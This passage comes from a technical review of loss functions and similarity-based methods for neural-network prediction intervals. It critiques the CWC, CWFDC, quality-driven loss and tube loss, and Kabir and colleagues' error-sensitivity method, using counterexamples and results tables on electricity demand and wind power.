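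Now suppose a forecaster states the full range from 0 to 1 on a random 90% of occasions and the single value 0.5 on the rest. The full range always contains the outcome and the single value never does, so coverage is again 90%. The average width and the CWC are both 0.90, so this uninformative forecast beats the perfect one, which scores 0.966. It would still win with coverage above 90%, because stating the full range on 95% of occasions gives a CWC of 0.95.

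The CWC is therefore not a proper score. The interval score, which at this target is the width plus 20 times the size of any miss, ranks the two forecasts correctly:

| Forecast | Coverage | CWC | Average penalty for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect interval | 90% | 0.966 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| Mix of full range and single value | 90% | 0.900 | 0.750 | 1.650 |

When the perfect interval misses, it does so by only 0.009 on average. The single value misses by 0.375.

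Khosravi and various co-authors had used the CWC both to train networks and to compare methods, in papers on electricity load, electricity prices and wind power. Pinson and Tastu argued that such comparisons cannot establish which intervals are better. *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2014) raised concerns about the CWC in the same issue of the journal.

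Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) also replied there, in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. They analysed how the CWC had affected their reported intervals and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. Kabir and colleagues (2019), who include both Khosravi and Nahavandi, credit this reply with the additive CWC and consider most of the controversy resolved. But the additive version does not fix the problem the counterexample shows. Both forecasts reach the coverage target, so no penalty applies, and the additive and continuous versions still give them 0.966 and 0.90.

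### Measuring how far off a miss is

The counterexample works because the CWC counts misses without measuring them. Several other losses include a distance. Luis Marín and colleagues proposed a mid-interval loss in 2016, and Marín, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction interval methodology based on fuzzy numbers*, extended their interval method to neural networks. The 2016 loss is

$$\beta_1 W + \beta_2 \sum_i \left(y_i-\frac{l_i+u_i}{2}\right)^2 + e^{-\eta(C-(1-\alpha))}.$$

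The middle term penalizes outcomes far from the centre of their interval, to keep the most likely values near the centre. But this distance doesn't depend on the interval's width, so the term doesn't reward the network for widening an interval when the outcome is uncertain. In the counterexample, every interval is centred on 0.5, and the uninformative forecast again gets the lower loss because its intervals are narrower.

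Another loss, the deviation information-based criterion, also fails on the counterexample because it adds the distances by which outcomes miss their intervals only if coverage is below the target.

The coverage width failure distance criterion (CWFDC), which Kabir and colleagues proposed in 2019, always includes the distance:

$$W + \rho D + \beta\,(1-\alpha+\delta-C)^2.$$

$D$ is the average distance from a missed outcome to the nearest bound, as a fraction of the outcomes' range. The last term penalizes coverage for being above or below a value slightly higher than the target. Kabir and colleagues used $\rho=1$ and $\beta=1000$, and they set the margin $\delta$ to $\alpha/50$ because coverage often drops a little on new data. On the counterexample, the CWFDC is 0.978 for the perfect interval and 1.279 for the mix, so the perfect interval correctly gets the lower loss.

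The CWFDC is closely related to the interval score. If 10% of outcomes are misses, $D$ is ten times the miss distance averaged over all examples, whereas the interval score adds twenty times that average. Setting $\rho=2$ would make the two match at the target coverage, so $\rho=1$ gives misses half the proper penalty.

*Optimal Prediction Intervals of Wind Power Generation*, by Wan, Xu, Pinson and colleagues, some of whom have criticized the CWC, uses the interval score directly to train intervals for coverage and sharpness. In the version that Kabir and colleagues tested, the loss is $2\alpha$ times the average interval score plus the absolute coverage error. With enough data, the true quantiles minimize both terms, so adding the coverage error does no harm.

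Kabir and colleagues trained at least 500 networks with each loss to predict British electricity demand five minutes ahead. The table gives their results for 90% intervals, with widths and distances as percentages of the range of demand. The last column combines the averages into a rough interval score.

| Loss | Average width | Average miss | Standard deviation of coverage between networks | Rough interval score |
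|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | 2.01 | 0.74 | 1.26 points | 3.48 |
| Deviation information-based criterion | 2.05 | 0.22 | 2.67 points | 2.49 |
| CWFDC | 2.29 | 0.23 | 0.41 points | 2.74 |
| Wan and colleagues' loss | 2.41 | 0.22 | 0.44 points | 2.85 |
| Mid-interval loss | 2.78 | 0.34 | 1.30 points | 3.45 |

The CWC gave the narrowest intervals but the worst interval score, because its misses were more than three times as large as those of the best losses. The deviation criterion did best on average, but its coverage varied so much that training a single network with it would be risky. The CWFDC looks like the safer choice. The same three losses did best for wind power, in the same order.

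Wan and colleagues' loss came only third, even though it contains the interval score. Kabir and colleagues trained all the networks by simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights. This search probably did not always get close to the minimum.

### Why a coverage count gives no gradient

Simulated annealing was common in this field because researchers believed that gradient descent could not minimize the CWC. Pearce and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with ten evenly spaced outcomes, a fixed lower bound and an upper bound that the network has to learn. Moving the upper bound slightly changes the width but usually not the number of outcomes inside, so the coverage penalty has zero slope and only the width affects the gradient. Gradient descent therefore moves the bound inwards, past one outcome after another. Coverage drops each time the bound passes an outcome, but the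 slope is undefined at that jump, so the coverage penalty never pushes the bound back out.

Their quality-driven loss replaces the count with a smooth approximation. For each example, let $k_i$ be 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and let

$$\tilde k_i = g\big(s(y_i-l_i)\big)\,g\big(s(u_i-y_i)\big), \qquad g(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is close to 1 well inside the interval and close to 0 well outside it. With $\tilde C$ for the average of $\tilde k_i$ over a batch of $n$ examples, the loss is

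$$\frac{\sum_i k_i\,(u_i-l_i)}{\sum_i k_i} + \lambda\,\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\max\big(0,\;1-\alpha-\tilde C\big)^2.$$

The first term averages the width over only those intervals that contain their outcome, so it does not reward narrowing an interval that has already missed. The second term comes from the likelihood of the number of hits, which is binomial with variance $n\alpha(1-\alpha)$ if each of the $n$ intervals independently contains its outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. Under a Gaussian approximation, the negative log-likelihood is proportional to the squared shortfall in hits divided by that variance. This term therefore penalizes the same percentage shortfall more in a larger batch, where it is less likely to be due to chance.

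Pearce and colleagues rescaled outcomes to a standard deviation of 1 and set $s=160$. The smooth count then changes from 95% to 5% within about 0.04 standard deviations, so only outcomes very close to a bound influence the coverage gradient, and those far outside their intervals have almost no effect. This may be one reason why training was fragile. It needed a lower learning rate and two to ten times as many passes through the data as likelihood training.

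*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) keeps the same combination of exact hits for the width and smooth hits for the coverage. The paper also reports a failed attempt to make training gentler by omitting the interval loss during the first fifth. Without the coverage penalty, the two bounds crossed in some runs and never recovered.

Pearce and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks trained with their quality-driven loss to ensembles trained with the Gaussian likelihood, using ten standard datasets and a 95% coverage target. They report that the quality-driven intervals were 11.6% narrower on average. This average leaves out two datasets on which those intervals covered more outcomes but were wider, and it drops to 7% without the yacht data, where the reduction was 43%. On several datasets the Gaussian intervals covered 98% or 99% of outcomes, so shrinking them to the target would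 have removed some of the difference. The results still suggest a modest benefit when the noise isn't Gaussian.

### Coverage where it is cheapest

The quality-driven loss ranks Pinson and Tastu's forecasts correctly, at 0.966 for the perfect interval and 1.00 for the mix, because it averages width only over intervals that contain the outcome, which the single values never do. But a similar trick that makes it rank forecasts wrongly is easy to find.

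Suppose that 90% of hours are calm, with demand forecasts off by at most 10 MW, and the other 10% are volatile, with forecasts off by up to 200 MW. Within these limits, all errors are equally likely. The correct 90% intervals are then 18 MW wide in calm hours and 360 MW wide in volatile ones. Another forecaster, which covers every calm hour with a 20 MW interval and gives a single value in volatile hours, also has 90% coverage overall.

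| Loss, in MW, without coverage penalties | Correct intervals | No interval in volatile hours |
|---|---|---|
| CWC | 52 | 18 |
| Quality-driven loss | 52 | 20 |
| CWFDC with $\rho=1$ | 54 | 118 |
| Interval score | 55 | 218 |

The CWC and the quality-driven loss both assign a lower loss to the second forecast, which has the same fault as the narrowest intervals in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation. The CWFDC assigns a lower loss to the correct intervals. But because its penalty for misses is small, the intervals that minimize the CWFDC at 90% overall coverage cover 91% of outcomes in calm hours and only 81% in volatile ones.

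*A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction* (Bach, 2025) explains why a loss with a fixed penalty for each miss can guarantee the coverage target only on average. Suppose the loss is the interval's width plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each miss. Widening the interval then lowers the expected loss as long as each extra megawatt adds more than $1/\lambda$ to the probability of containing the outcome. In volatile hours the probability is spread thinly, so an extra megawatt adds little, and a single penalty concentrates coverage in the calm hours. To get 90% coverage in every hour, the penalty has to be higher in volatile hours.

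*Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses one weight, between 0.2 and 0.5, for the width of all intervals, so Bach's objection seems to apply to it too.

Bach's own solution is to learn the best set of outcomes for every price at once and then choose a price for each input. The network learns a function $h(x,y)$, which is never positive, and at price $\lambda$ the set contains all outcomes for which $h$ is at least $-\lambda$. Adding up the losses for all prices gives, for an observed outcome $y$,

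$$\int h(x,z)\,dz + \tfrac12\,h(x,y)^2.$$

This loss is lowest when $h$ is minus one divided by the density, so each set contains the outcomes whose density is at least $1/\lambda$. It is convex in $h$, which makes it easier to minimize. However, Bach tested it only on synthetic data, and the set it produces can have several separate pieces.

### Tube loss

Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024), in *Tube Loss*, avoid the coverage count altogether. Their loss scores each example separately, using a dividing line $m = ru+(1-r)l$ inside the interval:

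$$\begin{cases}
(1-\alpha)(y-u) & \text{if } y>u,\\
\alpha\,(u-y) & \text{if } m\le y\le u,\\
\alpha\,(y-l) & \text{if } l\le y<m,\\
(1-\alpha)(l-y) & \text{if } y<l.
\end{cases}$$

With a 90% target and the default $r=0.5$, the penalty per megawatt of distance to the nearest bound is 0.9 for an outcome outside the interval and 0.1 for one inside. Both penalties have a usable slope, so gradient descent works without smoothing. The gradients on the upper bound cancel when one tenth of the outcomes above the dividing line lie above that bound, and those on the lower bound cancel when one tenth of the outcomes below the line lie below that bound. The interval then misses 10% of all outcomes. On Pinson and Tastu's example, the loss is 0.012 for the perfect interval and 0.045 for the mix.

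A smaller $r$ moves the interval down, which helps when outcomes have a long upper tail. In one experiment with such noise and an 80% target, lowering $r$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the width by 21.8% with little change in coverage. But the interval at $r = 0.5$ was wide to begin with, at 6.47, compared with 5.67 for the equal-tailed 80% interval of the known noise distribution. The interval at $r = 0.1$ is only about 11% narrower than that equal-tailed interval.

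Anand and colleagues also compared their tube loss with pairs of quantiles estimated with the pinball loss, using the same kind of noise and a 60% coverage target. Tube loss gave a width of 3.17, against 3.62 for the best pair. However, they tried only the central pair and two pairs shifted upwards, although the outcomes are densest lower down. The true 5% and 65% quantiles, a pair shifted downwards, are only 2.93 apart. Tube loss did train in less than a third of the time the quantile pairs took.

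Anand and colleagues give a proof that coverage approaches the target for any $r$ between 0 and 1, but the result appears to hold only for $r=0.5$. At other values the loss jumps at the dividing line, and moving the bounds also moves that line. For example, with outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, a target of 80% and $r=0.3$, the interval from 0.06 to 0.86 has the right coverage and an expected loss of 0.0464. The interval from 0.10 to 0.86 covers only 76% but has a lower loss, 0.0453. The jump doesn't affect the gradient used in training, which probably explains why the experiments reached the right coverage anyway. Users who change $r$ should check the coverage on separate data.

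### What a proper score leaves undecided

Even losses that aim for 90% coverage at every input can have different intervals as their optimum. Suppose that demand exceeds a guaranteed minimum by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 MW. All of these intervals contain that amount with a probability of 90%:

| Interval | Bounds (MW) | Width (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 to 230 | 230 |
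| Equal-tailed, the optimum of the interval score | 5 to 300 | 294 |
| Optimum of relaxed quantile regression | 8 to 393 | 385 |
| Optimum of Tube loss with $r=0.5$ | 10 to 470 | 461 |

Relaxed quantile regression, another loss from 2024, multiplies the outcome's distances from the two bounds. Anand and colleagues criticize it for being sensitive to outliers, but in this example their own default gives an even wider interval.

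Many users would want the shortest interval, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that for several broad classes of distributions, no loss can reward the shortest interval for every distribution in the class. One of their examples uses a 90% target and two distributions. The first has 90% of its probability between 0 and 1, so its shortest interval is 0 to 1. The second spreads that 90% evenly between 0 and 2, so its shortest interval is 0 to 2. Both have the remaining 10% between 2 and 5.

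Mixing a tiny share of the second distribution into the first leaves slightly less than 90% between 0 and 1, so the shortest 90% interval jumps to 0 to 2. But the expected loss of each interval changes only gradually with the share. If 0 to 1 has a lower expected loss than 0 to 2 under the first distribution, it still does when the share is small enough, so the loss rewards the wrong interval. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable loss exists for mixtures of Gaussians.

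The interval score is designed for intervals with equal tails, which matters when comparing forecasters who were asked only for "a 75% interval". Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, give an example with a skewed distribution. One forecaster states the shortest interval with exactly 75% coverage, which has a width of 0.13. Another aims for equal tails and gets the bounds slightly wrong, with a width of 0.19 and 70% coverage. The second forecaster gets the better score, 0.26 against 0.29, because only the second aimed for equal tails. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to abandon intervals and state whole distributions.

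That seems too drastic when the user can specify equal tails in advance. Equal tails are also more practical because squaring positive outcomes or taking their logarithm doesn't change which interval is correct, whereas it can change which interval is shortest.

The penalty for a near miss is also a matter of choice, and Kabir and colleagues (2023) list it among the unresolved debates. The interval score ties the penalty to the coverage target. It is 20 times the distance outside the interval for 90% intervals and 40 times for 95% intervals. If a megawatt of shortage costs a grid operator 20 times as much as a megawatt of extra reserve, the upper bound should be the 95% quantile. An operator with a different cost ratio should change the quantile and keep the loss proper.

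Equal-tailed intervals have other proper losses, such as one that measures widths and misses on a logarithmic scale. But Brehmer and Gneiting show that, apart from rescaling and terms that the forecast can't affect, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when the outcome and both bounds shift by the same amount.

Researchers also disagree about whether to penalize coverage above the target. The CWC and the quality-driven loss do not penalize it, although wider intervals raise their width terms. The mid-interval loss falls as coverage rises beyond the target. The CWFDC penalizes too much coverage in the same way as too little.

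The interval score needs no separate rule, because widening an interval eventually adds more to the score than it removes by preventing misses. For a correct Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 73 MW, the 90% interval has an expected score of 301. An interval that covers 80% scores 325, and one that covers 99% scores 381. An operator who wants 99% coverage should set that as the target, which raises the penalty for a miss to 200 times its distance from the interval.

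## Can similar past cases and error sensitivity replace a loss function?

In 2023, Kabir and colleagues responded to the dispute over interval losses by proposing to build each interval from similar past cases. They object that no interval loss is widely accepted, and that a network trained on one gives the user no way to look up the cases behind an estimate. Similarity-based methods avoid both problems, but Kabir and colleagues think these methods overlook inputs that affect the size of the error without affecting the prediction.

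Suppose a network predicts electricity demand from the temperature, how broken the cloud is and the phase of the moon, which is irrelevant. Temperature changes demand. Broken cloud makes rooftop solar output fluctuate, so demand on the grid is harder to predict even if its average stays the same. An input's prediction sensitivity is how fast the predicted outcome changes as that input changes, and in this example it is high only for temperature. An input's error sensitivity is how fast the predicted size of the error changes, and it is high only for cloud.

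Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification Neural Network from Similarity and Sensitivity*, used prediction sensitivity to choose similar cases. The 2023 paper adds error sensitivity. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) had already introduced a related measure, which calculates how strongly each input affects a network's predicted uncertainty, but it uses this measure to explain the network rather than to select past cases.

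### From errors to neighbours to bounds

The method works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the outcome.
2. Record its absolute error on every training case, and train an error predictor on those errors.
3. At each training case, calculate the slope of both networks with respect to each input. This gives the prediction sensitivities $S_p$ and the error sensitivities $S_e$.
4. Combine them into one weight per input, $S = S_e R + S_p(1-R)$, where $R$ is the variance of the absolute errors divided by the variance of the outcomes.
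5. Compare the case with every training case. For each input, take the difference as a share of that input's range and multiply it by the weight. The largest of these products is the deviation between the two cases.
6. Keep a fixed number of cases with the smallest deviations, sort their outcomes and read off the bounds.
7. Correct the bounds, which are too wide at this stage.
8. For each bound, train a final network that predicts it directly from the inputs.

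The sensitivities in step 4 have to be absolute values, because otherwise an input that raises demand and lowers the error would contribute two terms that partly cancel. The published formula, however, takes absolute values only of the errors.

The bounds in step 6 are too wide because similar cases are not identical. Suppose demand rises by 20 MW per degree, the neighbours' temperatures are spread evenly up to 5 degrees either side, and the noise has a standard deviation of 73 MW. The neighbours' outcomes then have a standard deviation of 93 MW. In Kabir and colleagues' illustration, only 5% of outcomes fall below a lower bound meant to have 10% below it. A small correction network learns to adjust for this, so a user who requests a 5% bound gets the neighbours' 10% bound. The correction depends only on the requested percentage, so it can fix overall coverage but leave intervals too wide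 where demand changes quickly with temperature and too narrow where it doesn't.

### Which past case is most similar?

In the demand example, let the prediction sensitivities for temperature, cloud and moon be (2, 0, 0), the error sensitivities be (0, 1, 0), and $R$ be 0.2. The combined weights are then (1.6, 0.2, 0). The table compares three past cases with tomorrow evening. The last three columns give each case's deviation, and the lowest deviation marks the most similar case.

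| Past case | Differences in temperature, cloud and moon | No weights | Prediction sensitivity | Both sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.480 |
| C | 0.105, 0, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.168 |

Without weights, the search picks B because it counts the phase of the moon against A and C. With prediction sensitivity alone, it picks A, which has nearly the right temperature but completely different cloud. If tomorrow's cloud is broken and A had a clear sky, A's demand is little help in estimating how uncertain tomorrow's demand is. With both sensitivities, the search picks C, which is the best choice.

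C wins only narrowly, and only if $R$ is above about 0.19. For Gaussian errors of constant spread, the variance of the absolute errors is 36% of the variance of the errors, so at an $R$ of 0.19 the predictor would leave more than half the variation in demand unexplained. Even with $R$ at 0.2, a search that accepts C as its last case allows cloud to differ by up to 84% of its range, compared with up to 10.5% for temperature.

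Weather forecasters faced the problem of weighting inputs earlier. Their analog ensemble takes the past forecasts most similar to the current one, and uses what was observed after them as a set of possible outcomes. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) describes the usual distance between a current forecast $F$ and a past one $A$:

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\sqrt{\sum_{j=-\tilde t}^{\tilde t}\big(F_{i,t+j}-A_{i,t'+j}\big)^2}.$$

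Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weather variable $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and the inner sum compares the two forecasts over a short time window. According to the paper, performance depends heavily on the weights. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) tried equal weights, weights based on each variable's correlation with rainfall, and weights based on how often a selection procedure chose the variable. The last two reflect a variable's connection with the outcome, not with the error.

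In Kabir and colleagues' method, the weights also vary from case to case. Their example is that a small change in the time of day matters more in the evening, when demand changes quickly, than at midnight. But a slope describes only the immediate surroundings of a case. At the evening peak, demand is neither rising nor falling, so its slope with respect to time is about zero. The search then gives time of day almost no weight and may include cases from several hours away, when demand was much lower.

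### Five datasets

Kabir and colleagues used two synthetic datasets and three real ones: life expectancy by country and year, with 1,649 complete entries, and ten years each of British electricity demand and wind power. For demand and wind, the inputs were the four latest values, the time of day and the day of the year. They trained 100 networks for each dataset and each coverage target. The table gives the average interval width as a fraction of the outcomes' range, first with prediction sensitivity alone and then with error sensitivity added.

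| Dataset | 95% target | 90% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-1 (synthetic) | 0.063 → 0.062 | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.060 → 0.059 |
| Dataset-3 (synthetic) | 0.191 → 0.190 | 0.185 → 0.185 | 0.180 → 0.178 |
| Life expectancy | 0.461 → 0.455 | 0.457 → 0.453 | 0.451 → 0.450 |
| Electricity demand | 0.171 → 0.169 | 0.167 → 0.165 | 0.164 → 0.162 |
| Wind power | 0.327 → 0.320 | 0.311 → 0.297 | 0.308 → 0.289 |

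With error sensitivity, average coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target in all fifteen combinations. Without it, average coverage was within 0.3 points in every combination except life expectancy with a 90% target, where it was 90.9%.

Error sensitivity never made the intervals wider on average, but most of the gains are tiny. Dataset-1 is a useful check on them because it has only one input. Multiplying every difference in that input by the same weight can't change which cases are closest, so both versions of the method should select the same neighbours. Yet the widths fell by about 1.6%, presumably through chance in training. The gains for Dataset-3, life expectancy and electricity demand are smaller than that, so they are weak evidence for error sensitivity.

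Wind power is the exception, with intervals 2.1%, 4.5% and 6.2% narrower at the three targets. At the 90% target, coverage also fell from 90.3% to 89.8%, which by itself would narrow a Gaussian interval by about 1.5%. At the 80% target, coverage barely changed, so the drop in width from 0.308 to 0.289 is the best result for error sensitivity in the paper. This result would be more convincing if Kabir and colleagues had reported how much the widths varied between networks.

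More strangely, the widths hardly depend on the coverage target. A Gaussian's 80% interval is 65% as wide as its 95% interval, and the ratio is 84% if outcomes are spread evenly between two limits. With error sensitivity, the ratio is 90% for wind power and between 94% and 99% for the other datasets. Unless outcomes cluster just inside the bounds, the 80% intervals must be much wider than necessary. The networks that Kabir and colleagues trained on interval losses show the same pattern, so the problem probably lies in how they trained networks generally.

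### The dataset where error sensitivity should help most

Dataset-3 resembles the demand example. One input determines the prediction, another controls the noise and the third has no effect. If error sensitivity improves the choice of neighbours anywhere, it should do so here, but the widths fell by only 0.001 at the 95% target, 0 at 90% and 0.002 at 80%. Networks trained directly on the CWFDC, the loss that also measures how far outcomes miss their intervals, gave narrower intervals at all three targets (0.179, 0.175 and 0.172) with equally accurate coverage.

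The variance ratio $R$ may explain this. A Gaussian 90% interval with a width of 0.185 corresponds to an error standard deviation of about 0.056. If the outcomes are spread evenly over their range, their standard deviation is 0.29 and $R$ is only about 0.014. Noise that varies with the input would raise $R$ somewhat. In the demand example, an $R$ of 0.014 gives cloud a weight of 0.014 and temperature 1.97, and the search picks A, as it does without error sensitivity.

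This formula reduces the role of error sensitivity twice. An accurate predictor makes small errors, so the slope of the error is already small compared with the slope of the prediction, and multiplying it by $R$ makes it smaller still. Error sensitivity therefore affects the choice of cases less as the predictor improves. Dividing each sensitivity by the standard deviation of the quantity it describes seems more natural, because it would put the two on a common scale. Kabir and colleagues show the effect of equal weights on one example case, where the interval was slightly wider than with the variance ratio, but the width of one interval isn't enough to tell which version chose the better neighbours.

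### How good are the intervals?

In the abstract of the journal version, Kabir and colleagues report superior performance "in most situations". They rank the new method first on Dataset-1, life expectancy and wind power, the CWFDC loss first on Dataset-3, and the CWC first on electricity demand. These rankings rely on the CWC and the CWFDC as measures of quality, and both can mislead.

For wind power at the 90% target, adding error sensitivity narrowed the intervals but doubled the CWC, from 0.311 to 0.625, because average coverage fell to 89.8%. For electricity demand at the 80% target, it brought coverage from 80.2% to 80.0% and narrowed the intervals slightly, without changing the average miss. The CWFDC, which rewards coverage slightly above the target, still got worse, from 0.212 to 0.228.

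A rough interval score, calculated from the reported average widths, coverage and misses, avoids these problems. These are the values for the 90% target, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Network trained on the CWFDC | Similar cases, prediction sensitivity | Similar cases, both sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-1 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| Dataset-3 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.215 |
| Life expectancy | 0.623 | 0.597 | 0.609 |
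| Electricity demand | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Wind power | 0.345 | 0.348 | 0.338 |

By this measure, using similar past cases works about as well as one of the better interval losses, and clearly better on Dataset-1. Adding error sensitivity helps slightly on Dataset-1, Dataset-3 and wind power, and makes no difference for electricity demand. It makes the results for life expectancy slightly worse, because more outcomes fall outside the intervals, and they fall further outside.

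The Bayesian baselines are too weak for the comparison to show much. One, built with Pyro, gave 95% intervals 1.2 to 2.0 times as wide as the full range of outcomes, so they covered every outcome. Another, TorchBNN, gives a slightly different prediction on each run, and Kabir and colleagues built intervals from the spread of those predictions. That spread reflects uncertainty about the network's weights but not the noise in the outcomes, so low coverage is expected. The 90% intervals covered as little as 50% of outcomes. Kabir and colleagues also trained only five Bayesian networks per setting.

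Networks trained on the Gaussian NLL, the CRPS or the pinball loss would have been more useful baselines. Kabir and colleagues report that a network trained with a cost function to estimate a single bound tends to output a constant. This is unsurprising for a loss that only counts coverage over the whole dataset, since one fixed bound can meet the coverage target. But the pinball loss is designed for estimating a single bound, and it rewards a bound that varies with the input.

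Wind power studies already use these measures. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026), for example, evaluates seven percentiles from the 5th to the 95th and combines them into an approximate CRPS. The same evaluation of neighbour-based intervals would show whether their bounds are in the right places at every level.

### Where the loss function remains

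Kabir and colleagues avoid choosing an interval loss, but they still train every network on some loss. That loss is probably squared error, since they say the networks learn a regression mean. The error predictor's loss determines what "the size of the error" means, and the final networks' loss determines how those networks smooth over differences between neighbouring bounds.

Reading a bound off the neighbours also minimizes a loss. The value that 95% of the neighbours' outcomes fall below has the lowest average pinball loss over those neighbours, and their mean and variance are the parameters with the lowest Gaussian NLL. The important difference is how each method selects the cases to pool. A network trained on the pinball loss shares information between similar cases through its weights, while a neighbour search uses an explicit list.

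Someone also has to choose how many neighbours to use, which again involves a scoring rule. Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, tuned this number on held-out data, using either the CRPS or the NLL. The NLL led them to use more neighbours than the CRPS on 18 of 22 datasets, and the same number on the other four. For predicting comments on Facebook posts, the usual choice was 15 neighbours under the CRPS and 301 under the NLL. This is probably because a few neighbours sometimes have nearly identical outcomes by chance, which makes their variance far too small, and the NLL penalizes this much more heavily than the CRPS does.

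A loss may also determine what counts as similar. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger, 2026) learns the weight of each input by maximizing the likelihood of a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outcomes. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty with a neighbour search and noise with a separate output trained on the Gaussian NLL.

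### Neighbours compared with likelihood

Brophy and Lowd's experiments are a much better test of neighbour-based uncertainty, because they use proper scores and stronger competitors. Their method, IBUG, starts from gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the training cases into groups called leaves, and two cases are similar if they land in the same leaf in many trees. IBUG keeps the trees' own prediction as the mean of a Gaussian and takes the variance from the outcomes of the most similar cases. It then adjusts the variance using held-out data. This adjustment improved the CRPS on 13 of the 22 datasets and never worsened it significantly.

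The most relevant competitor is CatBoost with uncertainty, which learns a mean and a variance by likelihood. On the CRPS, IBUG was significantly better on nine datasets and worse on eight, with five ties. Averaging the two methods' outputs beat CatBoost with uncertainty on 18 datasets and lost on two, and beat IBUG on 15 and lost on one. Similar cases therefore seem to be a useful addition to likelihood training, but these results give little reason to replace it with them.

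IBUG can also fit other distributions to the neighbours' outcomes. Brophy and Lowd report that this greatly improves the NLL, but the largest improvement should be treated with caution. On medical survey data, the NLL was −6.9 for IBUG with a Weibull distribution and 3.7 for CatBoost with a Gaussian, so IBUG's density at a typical outcome was about 40,000 times higher. The outcome is a person's use of medical care, so many people may well share the same value, such as zero. A flexible density can then lower the NLL by placing a narrow spike at that value, as it can with rounded demand records.

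One of the datasets appears to be the life expectancy data that Kabir and colleagues used. Brophy and Lowd's typical error was 1.65 years, so if their errors were Gaussian, a 90% interval would be about 5.4 years wide. Kabir and colleagues' 90% intervals are 0.453 of the range, or at least 18 years if life expectancies span 40 years or more. Much of this gap may arise because Brophy and Lowd included the country's name as an input, which let their model learn from the same country in other years. Still, the size of the gap suggests that a better predictor would have narrowed Kabir and colleagues' intervals far more than error sensitivity did.

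IBUG has the weakness that Kabir and colleagues describe. If cloud affects only the noise, splitting on it does not help trees predict demand, so two cases can share every leaf and still differ greatly in uncertainty. Counting shared leaves in a second set of trees, trained to predict the size of the error, might fix this. It would also test error sensitivity more fairly than the original experiments did, because it would use a strong predictor and would not need the variance ratio.

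### Using the neighbours' errors

Recent methods increasingly pool the errors a model made on similar cases. Subtracting each prediction from its outcome removes most of the variation that made Kabir and colleagues' initial bounds too wide. In the earlier example, if the predictor has learned that demand rises by 20 MW per degree, the neighbours' different temperatures no longer add to the spread, and their errors have a standard deviation of about 73 MW.

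This works only if the past errors are about as large as the errors on new cases would be. Kabir and colleagues calculate errors on the same data that trained the predictor, so those errors are likely to be too small. *Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* (2026) avoids this by dividing its 72,390 training dwellings into three parts and calculating each dwelling's error with a model that was not trained on that dwelling or others in its building group. For a new dwelling, it collects the errors on similar ones and gives closer matches more weight. The most distant match it keeps has 37% of the weight of an exact match.

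Even honest errors from similar cases don't guarantee the right coverage. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which retrieves errors from similar past situations and treats those above and below the prediction separately. Both papers therefore add a correction from conformal prediction, a technique for adjusting intervals with data that the model has not used. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

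1. Divide the absolute error on each held-out case by a local estimate of uncertainty, such as the spread of the neighbours' outcomes.
2. Sort these ratios and find the one that about 90% of them do not exceed. With 1,315 held-out cases it is the 1,185th smallest.
3. For a new case, multiply the local estimate by this ratio, and extend the interval by the result on either side of the prediction.

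The interval then contains the outcome with at least 90% probability, however good or bad the model and the local estimate are. The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Electricity demand that drifts over the years violates this condition. The guarantee is also only an average over all inputs, so a poor choice of neighbours can still give too little coverage on volatile evenings and too much on calm ones. *Localized conformal model selection* (2026) builds on a variant that gives more weight to held-out errors near the new input.

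Lei-Cramer and colleagues tested neighbour-based scaling on a model of nuclear fusion experiments. From an X-ray image, the model infers how uneven the energy driving the implosion was. They reduced each image to six numbers and measured the spread of the true answers among the 30 most similar of 90,000 training images. For comparison, they scaled the intervals by how much the model's answer varied when they ran it 30 times. The results are for a 90% target and two kinds of unevenness:

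| Interval | Mode 2: median width | Mode 2: coverage | Mode 1: median width | Mode 1: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 0.152 | 89.8% | 0.121 | 89.8% |
| Scaled by the model's own variation | 0.144 | 90.5% | 0.112 | 89.0% |
| Scaled by neighbours | 0.152 | 88.4% | 0.113 | 88.6% |

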